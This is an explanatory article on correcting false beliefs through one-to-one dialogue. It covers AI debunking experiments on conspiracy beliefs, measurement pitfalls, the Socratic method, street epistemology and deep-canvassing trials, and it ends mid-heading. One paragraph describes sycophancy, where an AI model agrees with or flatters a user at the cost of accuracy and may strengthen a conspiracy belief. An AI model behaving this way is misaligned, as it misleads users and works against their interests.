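# Correcting mistaken beliefs through one-to-one dialogue, and what AI assistants can do with it

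## What it means to correct a mistaken belief in conversation

Correcting a mistaken belief in conversation means leading another person, through a one-to-one exchange, to give up a claim that the available evidence clearly contradicts. The practice is at least as old as Socrates. Psychologists, political scientists and counsellors have since tested several versions of it, and in recent years researchers have used an AI as one of the two speakers.

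*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a study in which 336 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory had a short typed conversation with an AI about their reasons for believing it. They rated the theory before and after on a scale where 0 means "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". Their mean rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among 203 others who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Most people in the first group who began above 50 still rated their theory at 50 or higher afterwards, but 23.1 per cent finished below it.

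### When a lower rating is a correction

The number 66 is a belief rating, a person's stated confidence that a claim is true. People can state a lower number for several reasons, some of which don't involve learning anything.

People may report a change of belief only because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see. In a meta-analysis of trials on 27,996 people, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Lukasz Stasielowicz classed a significant portion of the trials as at high risk of bias, largely because participants who read arguments against a theory can easily work out the purpose of the study. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, adds that few of the trials checked beliefs again later. Later checks help because the wish to please an experimenter should fade sooner than a real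 change of mind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that conspiracy beliefs fell by about 20 per cent and that the reduction remained two months later. However, *Science* has since alerted readers to inconsistencies in that paper's reporting and dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*).

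Another possibility is that people defer to the AI, taking it for a neutral expert and accepting its conclusion without weighing the argument. Someone who does this would be just as easily moved towards a falsehood. A narrower problem is the wording of the statement that participants rate. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI writes this statement and often includes the evidence the participant mentioned. A believer might concede that a particular photograph proves nothing and so lower the rating, while remaining sure of the plot.

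The person may also have become more doubtful about everything. To detect this, researchers need ratings of true claims as well as false ones. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Researchers usually calculate it as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false claims. If a reader rates true headlines at 70 and false ones at 40, discernment is 30. If a warning about fake news lowers both ratings by ten points, the reader believes the false headlines less, but discernment is still 30. Guay and colleagues argue that such a warning can do more harm than good, since people see far more true news than false.

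*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all lowered belief in accurate information as well as false information. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people tell true news from false fairly well, but that when they err, they tend to doubt true news. Ratings of a single false claim, like the 80 and the 66, cannot show whether someone has corrected a mistaken belief or become more doubtful of information in general.

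### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

Here, "mistaken" applies only to claims that evidence can settle, such as whether a particular tax cut raised revenue, and not to preferences, such as wanting lower taxes. Researchers often rely on professional fact-checkers to decide which claims are false. In the conspiracy experiments, participants named their own theory. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracies are real, so a theory counts as mistaken because of the evidence against it, not because it alleges a plot.

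A belief about a fact also differs from an attitude, such as warmth or hostility towards a group, and from a behaviour, such as getting vaccinated. Studies of conversation measure all of these, and a method that changes one may leave the others alone. The clearest numbers come from eight experiments on fact-checks during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants. According to the corrected figures in *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, the fact-checks moved factual beliefs about thirteen times as far as they moved feelings towards the people and institutions in question. (The original article's figures implied a factor of fifty-five; a coding error had shrunk the effect on attitudes.)

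*As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, offers an explanation. People draw wider inferences from a false claim, for instance about someone's character, and corrections rarely address those inferences. A reader may accept that a politician never made a cruel remark and still think the politician is cruel. Changing someone's beliefs therefore does not necessarily change their vote or prejudices. Similarly, a conversation that makes someone friendlier towards a group has not necessarily corrected any belief about it.

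### Asking, listening and telling

Conversational methods differ in what the person trying to correct the belief mainly does. In the Socratic method, that person asks questions about things the believer already accepts, and the answers should lead the believer to see that the belief is mistaken. Street epistemology, a modern relative, consists of asking how someone came to a belief and how reliable that way of reaching it is, without arguing against the belief itself.

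Other methods rely mainly on listening. In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a voter exchange personal stories on the doorstep, without judgment. In motivational interviewing, a counselling style, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and gives information only with permission. Deep canvassers usually hope to change attitudes and counsellors usually hope to change behaviour, so their results may not apply to factual beliefs.

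The third approach is debunking dialogue, in which the other party listens to a person's reasons for a false belief and answers them with evidence and argument. The AI in the opening example did this.

The three approaches rest on different views of why people stay wrong. A Socratic questioner assumes that the person already knows enough to see the error but has not made the connection. A canvasser or counsellor assumes that people defend a belief when they feel judged and reconsider it otherwise. Someone who answers with evidence assumes that the person lacks information, or has never heard a good reply to the point that persuaded them. This last approach requires the most knowledge. As Costello and colleagues point out, even a well-informed human knows only a small fraction of the counterevidence relevant to the theories that strangers might bring up, which is one reason to expect an AI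 to do well at it. In practice the approaches mix, since a good debunker listens first and a skilled questioner can include a fact in a question.

All three can also become manipulation. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they have no agreed theory of where it begins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. A workable test for correcting beliefs is whether the change depends on reasons the person could inspect. A doctor who shows a worried parent the results of a vaccine trial passes the test, because the parent can question the trial. The doctor would fail it by playing on the parent's guilt, or by pretending to share the parent's religion to win trust.

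The test is hard to apply when the doctor gives only true and relevant reasons but deliberately leaves out a side effect the parent would have wanted to know about. The parent can inspect every reason given and still not see that something is missing. Some philosophers count this as manipulation too, even when the conclusion is correct. Inspectable reasons may also be false. The parent could check an invented statistic, but few people check in the middle of a conversation. A change of mind therefore counts as a correction only if the reasons behind it are sound as well as open to inspection.

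### How to read the experiments

Belief ratings can fall through regression to the mean, even if nobody says anything persuasive. The conspiracy experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher. Some of them will have given a rating that was higher than usual for them that day, through mood or carelessness, and will tend to give a lower, more typical one when asked again.

The remedy is a control condition, a comparison group that goes through the same procedure without the part being tested. Costello and colleagues had their control participants talk with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Assigning participants at random means that the groups differ at the start only by chance. If belief then falls by the same amount in both groups, the conversation about the belief had no effect.

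Suppose 100 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believe, and their average belief rating falls from 80 to 66. Another 100 discuss cats and dogs instead, and their average belief rating for their own conspiracy theories falls from 80 to 79. The effect of discussing the theory is 14 minus 1, or 13 points. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If the starting ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the effect size, written *d*, is 13 divided by 15, or about 0.87, close to the 0.88 found in the real experiment.

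Effect sizes from different papers are less comparable than they look, because *d* depends on the spread of the ratings and on the formula used. The same 13 points would give a *d* of 0.52 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 25, and a study that admits only believers starts with a narrow spread, which raises *d*. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues divided a fall of 10.9 points by the average of the standard deviations before and after the conversation, which gave 0.54. Dividing by only the standard deviation before the conversation would have given 0.70.

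Comparing the debunking group with a control group removes regression to the mean but not compliance, because the control group's chat about cats gives participants no hint that they ought to lower their rating. Dropout can also bias the result. In the second experiment, 5.1 per cent of those in the debunking dialogue left before the final rating, against 2.4 per cent of the control group. If the most irritated believers left, the average would overstate the AI's effect. Costello and colleagues recalculated the result on the assumption that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found an effect of 12.5 points.

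The AI in these studies is a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on text and produces replies. LLMs also run today's chat assistants. Researchers and companies steer a model with a system prompt, which gives it hidden instructions on how to behave in the conversation. The same model can argue against a conspiracy theory under one system prompt and chat about pets under another. An assistant without instructions to argue may show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A sycophantic assistant could leave the believer's rating at 80 or raise it to 90.

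### The dispute over one-way corrections

The fall from 80 to 66 surprised researchers because ordinary corrections, such as a fact-check or a retraction at the foot of an article, were thought to work poorly. The systematic review *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023) covered 25 studies and found that most of the interventions did not change conspiracy beliefs. According to Dolan, Stasielowicz's later and larger analysis put the average effect at 0.16, with better results when the intervention checked specific claims or gave another explanation of the event.

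Laboratory studies of memory and reasoning produced similar findings. In a standard experiment, people read a report that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water. They then read a retraction stating that there is no evidence against the company and that it met all standards. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people build a mental model of the event as they read and never fully rebuild it after the retraction, partly because removing the company would leave the dead fish in the report unexplained. Another is that they store both statements and the false one comes to mind more easily.

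*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the two accounts on 435 people by varying when readers learned whether a source was a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Credibility made a difference only if readers knew of it before they read the statement, which favours the first account. Forgetting cannot fully explain the effect, because participants in the six experiments of *To be continued* often used a retracted claim while recognising it as misleading, and gave its relevance and explanatory value as their reasons. A retraction works better if it includes an alternative cause, though some of the effect often remains. A conversation has an advantage over a printed notice here, because whoever is making the correction can find out what the false claim explains for the person who believes it.

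The effect of a correction on beliefs also fades. In the experiments from the 2020 election, 48.9 per cent of the initial effect remained after one week. After more than two weeks, the estimate was 34.3 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The original article reported a detectable effect at that point, but the *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws that claim.

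A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, not successful. The published effect size was 0.19, later corrected to 0.11, and neither differs reliably from zero. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis and confirmed its main results, though they found discrepancies in some of their further checks. Researchers have since debated how to interpret the effect size.

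Chan and Albarracin had combined two quantities. The correction effect measures how far a correction reduced false belief, by comparing people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the claim. The persistence effect measures how much false belief remained, by comparing the corrected group with people who never saw the claim. They gave the second quantity a minus sign and pooled it with the first. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost makes the diet appear to have done nothing. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also blame the null result on pooling two distinct effects, and estimate that 35 per cent of the papers they examined had cited it as evidence that corrections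 do little or nothing.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the method. Only 28 per cent of the experiments reported both effects, so pooling let them use more of the evidence, and they were mainly interested in what makes corrections work better or worse. They used "debunking" to mean eliminating a misconception, not just weakening it. They write that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect", and by their count only six of the 52 papers citing them were written by people who had read them that way. In an answer to Simmons, they give the two figures separately, as 0.39 for correction and minus 0.34 for persistence.

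The two sides disagree less about these data than about how to summarize them. One-way corrections of science misinformation reduce false belief but leave much of it in place. The 0.39 estimate may also be too high. When Chan and Albarracin plotted the correction effects against their precision, they did not find the weak and negative results expected by chance, which suggests that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail.

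## How the Socratic method is supposed to expose error

The Socratic method relies on what people already believe, whereas a fact-check gives readers new evidence. Most of what scholars know about the method comes from Plato's dialogues, in which a character called Socrates questions Athenians about courage, piety and other virtues.

### Refuting a general on courage

Scholars call Socrates' form of refutation the elenchus, from a Greek word for testing or refuting. Gregory Vlastos, a historian of philosophy, started the modern debate about it with a 1983 article, which *Socratic Philosophizing* (Wolfsdorf, 2012) reviews along with the replies. In Vlastos's account, a person asserts a claim, p, as their own opinion. Socrates gets them to agree to other statements, q and r. He argues, and they accept, that q and r together entail that p is false. Socrates then declares p false.

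In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates asks a general named Laches what courage is. Laches answers that a courageous man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates replies that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that people also show courage at sea, in illness and in poverty. Laches then suggests that courage is a certain endurance of the soul. Socrates' argument against this has three parts:

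- p: Courage is endurance.
- q: Courage is fine, in the sense of noble.
- r: Foolish endurance is not fine, because it does harm.

If courage is endurance, then foolish endurance is a kind of courage. But Laches has agreed that courage is fine and that foolish endurance is not, so he gives up his definition and accepts a narrower one, that courage is wise endurance.

Socrates tests the new definition with examples. One soldier holds his ground because he has worked out that help is coming and that his side has more men and a better position. An enemy soldier holds out against him without these advantages. Laches thinks the enemy soldier is braver, though his endurance is more foolish. He also thinks people who climb down wells without the skill for it are braver than experts who do. These judgments imply that courage is foolish endurance, which Laches has just called harmful. He is annoyed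 because he feels he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words.

Socrates usually insists that people say what they really think. In *Plato's Philosopher*, Davidson cites an exchange in which Protagoras, a famous teacher, offers to grant a point if Socrates wishes, and Socrates angrily refuses. A contradiction among someone's sincere beliefs means they are wrong about something, but a person who grants a point only for the sake of argument can just take it back.

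### Why give up this belief and not another?

Vlastos saw a problem with the last step. The argument about courage shows only that p, q and r cannot all be true, so Laches could have kept p and rejected r. His later judgments even suggest that he should have, since he admires the soldier who holds out foolishly against the odds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) gives a similar case. Euthyphro, a religious expert, defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods, and then accepts ideas that contradict this. Socrates asks him for a new definition without considering that the other ideas might be wrong. But Socrates did sometimes notice the choice. Potter's *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* points to a passage where Socrates recognises that Protagoras could reject either of two conflicting claims.

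Vlastos's solution was that Socrates assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation, and that his own moral beliefs were consistent. Together these assumptions imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true, because if one were false, he would also hold true beliefs that contradicted it. Socrates accepts q and r, so they must be true and p must be false. If Laches rejected r to save p, Socrates could find other beliefs of Laches' that contradict p. According to Vlastos, Socrates based both assumptions on his long experience of debate.

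Richard Kraut replied that Socrates needed no such guarantee. Every argument has premises that it does not defend, and Socrates chose ones he found compelling. Kraut also doubted that Socrates could expect to have a new argument ready each time an opponent changed a premise. Vlastos then conceded that only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, contains evidence for the assumption about false moral beliefs. In earlier dialogues, he wrote, Socrates picks premises so reasonable and well entrenched that people are unlikely to abandon them to save their claim.

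Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith argued that experience could not have supported that assumption anyway, because a refutation shows that beliefs conflict but not which of them are true. They also pointed out that Vlastos assumed consistency only among Socrates' moral beliefs, while the true beliefs that contradict a false moral belief might concern non-moral matters. Socrates could therefore hold a false moral belief without any conflict among his moral beliefs. Consistency alone does little to show that beliefs are true, since a person can believe without contradiction that Socrates was married to Xanthippe and that he could fly.

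Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, concludes that the elenchus, Socrates' method of cross-examination, can only reveal that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Socrates requires only that the person believe the premises he uses against a claim. Since the person also believes the claim, Socrates has no grounds for treating the premises as more credible. On this view, the elenchus can still show that someone with conflicting beliefs about courage does not know what courage is, even if nobody can tell which belief is wrong.

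Others have looked for a reason to trust the premises more than the claim. According to Wolfsdorf's review, Adams argued that Socrates often provides such a reason during the conversation. When a young man called Charmides defines temperance as calmness, Socrates lists many activities in which vigour is better than calmness. The definition fails because the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence for it. This is a good answer to Vlastos's problem, but it makes the elenchus more like ordinary argument from evidence.

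Even in Plato's dialogues, the method seldom persuades people that they are ignorant. Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates, and Socrates tests 21 of them on some claim to wisdom. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept their ignorance. Others revise their answer, leave angrily, or, like Laches, admit only that they cannot express what they know. Plato made success this rare even though he admired Socrates. But he composed these conversations, so the count is not evidence of how real people respond.

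### Doubling a square

Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924) contains an example from geometry, where anyone can check the answer. While talking with Meno, Socrates questions an enslaved boy from Meno's household. Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet, then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be.

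The boy says that the sides must be twice as long, or 4 feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is 16, not 8. The right length must be more than 2 and less than 4, so the boy tries 3, which gives an area of 9. Asked again, he answers, "I for one do not know."

The Greek word for being at a loss in this way is *aporia*. Socrates compares its effect to the shock of a torpedo, a fish that stuns whatever touches it, and argues that the shock has done the boy good. The boy still does not know the answer, but he no longer thinks he does. Socrates says he will now be glad to look for it, whereas before he would have confidently told any audience that doubling a square's area requires doubling the length of its sides.

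*Curiosity as Non Sequitur of Socratic Questioning* disputes this last step, arguing that questioning may not cause curiosity, since the people who learn most in the dialogues were already curious at the start. Benson also gives some reason for doubt, counting seven people who accept their ignorance, of whom only Meno and the boy continue the conversation afterwards.

Socrates then leads the boy to the solution. He adds three more squares to the original, making a large square with sides of 4 feet and an area of 16. He draws a diagonal across each of the four small squares so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square of area 4 into halves of area 2, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8, twice that of the original. Its side is the diagonal of the original square, which is √(2² + 2²) = √8, or about 2.83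 feet. No whole number or fraction equals √8, so the boy could not have found the length by guessing them.

Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions. He says the boy is recollecting something he already knew. In another dialogue, the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife. He claims to have no wisdom of his own, but he helps others bring forth their ideas and then examines whether the ideas are sound. In both accounts the ideas come from the learner.

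### Did the boy learn, or only agree?

The objection that Socrates' questions contain the answer is stronger against the second half of the lesson, where he draws the diagonals himself and the boy has little to do but count and agree. In the first half, the boy proposes 4 feet without any hint. Socrates then steers him towards 3 by narrowing the range, but simple multiplication refutes both answers. The questions therefore let the boy discover his error, even though they later give him most of the solution.

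Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues repeated the lesson with modern participants in *From ancient Greece to modern education* (2011). Battro, who helped run the experiment, describes it in *Neurosciences and the human person* (2012). The researchers turned the dialogue into 50 standard questions and put them to 58 high school and college students, one at a time, with pen and paper for the drawings. On 28 of the questions, every participant gave the same answer as the boy. Where the boy had made a mistake, most participants made the same one.

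The researchers took this as evidence of intuitions that people share across centuries and cultures. Another explanation is that many of the questions leave little room for any answer but yes, but this cannot explain the shared mistakes, because a question about the length of a side allows any number as an answer. The mistaken belief that doubling the area requires doubling the side seems to come from the learners themselves.

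At the end, the researchers asked participants to double a square of a different size, and almost half failed. *Socratic method tested* (2011), a blog post that quotes the paper, gives the failure rates as 57.1 per cent of adolescents and 32.4 per cent of adults. With 58 participants, those rates would fit 12 of 21 adolescents and 12 of 37 adults, or 41 per cent overall. The post also notes that participants had only one lesson and no chance to practise, and that the experiment did not show that any other teaching method works better.

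*Producing or reproducing reasoning* (Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, 2017) added a control group. It studied 81 teenagers at two science camps in Patagonia. At one camp, a researcher taught a version of the lesson to the whole class, asking 23 questions that the students answered in writing. At the other, the students did a quiet activity instead. Everyone then had three minutes to double a 2 × 2 square, the same size as the one in the lesson. In the class that had the lesson, 57 per cent succeeded, compared with none of the control group.

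The students who succeeded could also apply what they had learned to other problems. They solved 63 per cent of four further problems related to the diagonal, such as drawing a square with half the area. Classmates who had failed to double the square solved 17 per cent and the control group 11 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The lesson helped about half the class a great deal and had little measurable effect on the rest. The researchers suspect that the students who benefited already had the right background knowledge.

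The success rate of 57 per cent leaves out nine students who could not answer the final question of the lesson. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to roughly 44 per cent. But 78 per cent of the class answered that question correctly and would have passed if the test had ended there. Agreement at the end of a Socratic conversation can therefore greatly overstate what someone has understood. A person might accept each step of an argument against a conspiracy theory but be unable to reconstruct the argument an hour later.

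Neither experiment compared questions with a plain explanation of the same geometry. The results show that Socratic questioning can correct a mistake, but not that it does so better than an explanation. The participants also had no reason to defend their mistake, whereas someone might defend a political or religious belief.

### Street epistemology

Unlike Socrates, a questioner in street epistemology does not look for a contradiction. The philosopher Peter Boghossian proposed the practice in *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, and later wrote a more general guide to difficult conversations with James Lindsay, *How to Have Impossible Conversations*. Street Epistemology, an organisation that promotes the practice, quotes Boghossian's description of the practice's core as "not changing beliefs, but changing the way people form beliefs".

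The conversation has four main steps:

1. Agree on one specific claim to discuss.
2. Ask how confident the person is that it is true, for example from 0 to 100.
3. Ask for the main reason behind that number.
4. Ask whether the same kind of reason could equally support a false belief.

Practitioners also give advice on how to conduct the conversation. Street Epistemology's *A method and a movement* puts building trust before any of these steps. Perth Skeptics' *The Art of Asking Questions* (2019) recommends asking for consent and staying as neutral as possible, so that people do not shape their answers to suit the questioner. For the last step, Reagle, in *Street Epistemology*, suggests asking whether we would accept a similar belief from a foreign ideology. For instance, a Christian who relies on a feeling of certainty might consider that a Hindu can have the same feeling about different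 gods.

Suppose a woman believes that a copper bracelet relieves her arthritis. She puts her confidence at 90 out of 100, and her main reason is that the pain eased within a week of her putting it on. The questioner asks whether someone with a useless bracelet could have had the same experience. She may reply that arthritis pain comes and goes, and that people tend to buy a bracelet when the pain is at its worst, in which case she has noticed regression to the mean without anyone explaining it.

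Probability theory shows how far her confidence should fall. A reason supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely to arise if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose she would have given the bracelet a 50 per cent chance of working before she tried it. Suppose also that her pain had an 80 per cent chance of easing within a week if the bracelet works, and a 60 per cent chance if it does nothing. Her confidence should then be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent, instead of 90. If the two chances were equal, the easing of her pain would not be evidence either way, and her confidence should return to 50 per cent.

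If its premises are true, the elenchus shows that a claim is false. Street epistemology can show only that a reason is weak, and a claim with a weak reason behind it may still be true. Nothing the woman has learned rules out that the bracelet works. Practitioners have not always kept this in mind. The organisation itself says that between 2015 and 2016 they emphasised lowering people's confidence, which made the practice look like a campaign for scepticism. Researchers have since tested a chatbot that practises street epistemology, and others have proposed AI assistants that question their users Socratically.

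### What the theory predicts

If Socrates was right, people should change their minds more when they find a contradiction themselves than when someone tells them about it. When they find it themselves, they cannot dismiss the source, because they believe every premise and have followed each step of the reasoning. A proper test would lead one group through a counterargument with questions, give another group the same counterargument as a plain statement, and compare their belief ratings afterwards.

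The advantage may be smaller than the theory suggests. The questioner guides the person to the contradiction by choosing the premises and their order, and the person may notice this and resist. Being led into a contradiction can also be humiliating. In Plato's *Apology*, as Benson recounts, Socrates blames his prosecution on the anger of men whose ignorance he and his young imitators had exposed.

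On this theory, true beliefs should also survive questioning. True statements cannot contradict one another, so every contradiction involves at least one falsehood, and someone who keeps removing contradictions should eventually be left with only true beliefs. Vlastos's problem makes this doubtful, because a person who finds a contradiction still has to choose which belief to drop, and may drop a true one. Davidson argues that making our beliefs consistent may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it.

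A mother might believe that the measles vaccine does not cause autism. She also knows that her nephew was diagnosed with autism soon after his injection, and she assumes that any condition that appears soon after an injection was caused by it. These beliefs conflict, and the false one is her assumption about cause. A questioner who opposes vaccines could use the conflict to make her give up her true belief instead. Every question could be fair in form, and she would feel that she had reached the conclusion herself.

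Brickhouse and Smith, in later work that Wolfsdorf describes, suggest that people who find that their beliefs conflict drop whichever belief they hold less firmly. Brickhouse and Smith recognise that the elenchus would therefore make someone a worse person if their deepest moral convictions were wrong and their weaker ones right. Socrates avoided this worry by holding that people's deepest moral beliefs are right. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust people's deepest beliefs about vaccines or secret plots. A committed conspiracy theorist who learns that a trusted newspaper contradicts the theory may stop trusting the newspaper.

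People may also lack the true beliefs they need to expose their error. The boy could discover his mistake because he could multiply and count squares. Someone who wrongly thinks a tax cut raised revenue cannot discover the mistake by examining their own beliefs if they have never seen the revenue figures. The questioner must then supply the figures, and the conversation becomes partly a debunking dialogue.

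Street epistemology can also weaken true beliefs, because most people hold many of them for reasons that sound poor under questioning. Someone may be 99 per cent sure that the Earth orbits the Sun because a teacher said so. If asked whether teachers have ever taught falsehoods, they would have to say yes, and might lower their confidence to 80 per cent. The mistake is to treat a fallible reason as worthless. A teacher's word is good evidence if teachers are right about such things far more often than they are wrong, so the questioner should also ask how often that kind of reason leads to false beliefs.

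## Trials of canvassing, counselling and therapy conversations

Voters with strong views on immigration, parents who fear vaccines and patients who believe that someone is plotting against them often have reasons to defend their beliefs, unlike students doubling a square. Canvassers, counsellors and therapists have each developed a way of talking with such people, and researchers have tested all three in randomised trials. Canvassing trials measure attitudes, while trials of vaccine counselling measure attitudes, intentions and sometimes whether people get vaccinated. Trials of therapy for delusions come closest to testing the correction of a factual belief, because they measure how sure patients are that the belief is true.

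### What a deep canvasser does

In 2018, canvassers from community groups in Tennessee and California knocked on voters' doors to talk about unauthorised immigrants. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes the script. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks of a policy and what they see on each side of the issue. The two then exchange stories about immigrants they have known. Next, the canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they needed it. If the voter says something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser expresses no disapproval and asks to hear more. The aim is for voters to work out how their own story bears on the issue, and to say so aloud. The canvasser waits until then to address common misconceptions and argue for more welcoming policies. Finally, the voter says whether the conversation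 changed their mind, and why.

The method is based on the assumption that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image, because giving way means admitting an error and perhaps being manipulated. An argument is also easier to dispute than a story about one person. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can reply that they still compete for jobs.

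This is also a reason to be wary of the method. Kalla and Broockman write that absorption in a story puts people in "a less critical state of mind". A true story about one deserving immigrant is weak evidence about immigrants in general, and an opponent of immigration could tell an equally true story about a violent immigrant.

### A retraction and a real trial

The best-known early evidence for such conversations turned out to be worthless. In December 2014, *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green on doorstep conversations about same-sex marriage. According to BITSS, a social science transparency initiative, LaCour and Green claimed that short conversations with gay canvassers changed people's minds and that the change spread to their relatives. The following May, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) reported in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that the participants'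 starting answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in a national survey, and that the later changes looked like random noise with a perfectly regular distribution.

*Science* retracted the paper nine days later. Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour’s objections* (2015) reprints the notice, which states that the paper misrepresented the payments to participants and the sources of funding, and that LaCour had not produced the original data. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not.

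The retraction left open whether the method works. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, this time on prejudice against transgender people. They worked with the Los Angeles LGBT Center, which had featured in the retracted paper. They recruited voters by post for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, and randomly assigned 1,825 of them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Of these, 501 came to the door. Because people who answer the door may differ from people who don't, the recycling conversation was used to identify those in the comparison group who would have answered.

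In the ten-minute conversation about transgender people, canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences. Afterwards, these voters felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than the recycling group did, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. The groups still differed after three months. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Voters were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the canvassers wanted, because the surveys contained dozens of unrelated questions and the researchers found no sign that voters connected the surveys with the canvassers.

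The evidence on political views is weaker. Three days and three weeks after the conversation, the two groups gave equal support to a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", which canvassers had explained to the other group. They registered a plan to define it in the survey from the sixth week. With the definition included, the other group supported the law more than the recycling group did, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and a gap remained after everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Registering the plan made it harder for the researchers to pick a favourable analysis, but they changed the question only after two surveys had found no difference between the groups.

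### Stories and arguments

Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. The most informative comparison comes from the conversations about immigration. One group of voters had the full conversation. A second group had the same conversation without the exchange of stories, which left only the arguments and the corrections of common misconceptions. A third group talked briefly about something else. The table gives the average effects on attitudes in all three experiments and in the Miami trial, each compared with a talk on an unrelated topic.

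| Conversation | Average length | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami, stories and video | about 10 minutes | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 |
| Transgender people, personal stories and video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

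The effect of arguments alone was indistinguishable from zero and reliably smaller than the effect of the full conversation. However, the full conversation lasted twice as long, so extra time and attention might explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman point out that in the experiment with the video, the longer conversation worked no better than the shorter one. This makes that explanation somewhat less likely, but both of those conversations contained a story and neither was as short as five minutes.

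The effect of the full conversation lasted until the final survey, about four and a half months later on average. By then the effect on policy views (*d* = 0.08) was clearer than the effect on prejudice (*d* = 0.05), which could have been due to chance.

The surveys' main measures covered support for policies and feelings, such as whether the voter would mind living near undocumented immigrants, rather than factual beliefs. Voters in the arguments-only group may have accepted a correction but kept their opinion, as readers of fact-checks often do. The choice of measures may therefore partly explain why facts failed in canvassing but worked in chats about conspiracy theories.

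### How small is 0.08?

An effect of *d* = 0.08 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 53rd. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many social psychologists would call this small. The AI debunking dialogue's effect on conspiracy beliefs, 0.88, is eleven times as large.

But that comparison is unfair to canvassing. The conspiracy experiment included only believers who had agreed to take part in a study, and the 0.88 comes from ratings they gave straight after the chat. The canvassing figure averages surveys taken days to months later and includes people who opened the door but declined to talk. For voters who got as far as giving their opinion on the policy, the estimated effect is 0.12.

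One survey question asked about legal status for people who had been brought to the United States illegally as children and had graduated from an American high school. The full conversation raised the share of voters who strongly supported this by 4.7 percentage points, so a campaign would gain one strong supporter for every 21 people who came to the door. At 11 minutes each, that is about four hours of talking, besides the walking and the unanswered doors. Some of the gain probably came from people who already leaned towards support. The share of all the policies that voters supported, strongly or not, rose by only 2.2 points, which falls just short of statistical significance.

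A campaign might still find this worthwhile, since many other doorstep persuasion programmes have had no measurable effect. But Kalla and Broockman warn that changing an election result or overall public opinion would take a very large number of conversations.

### Does the listening matter?

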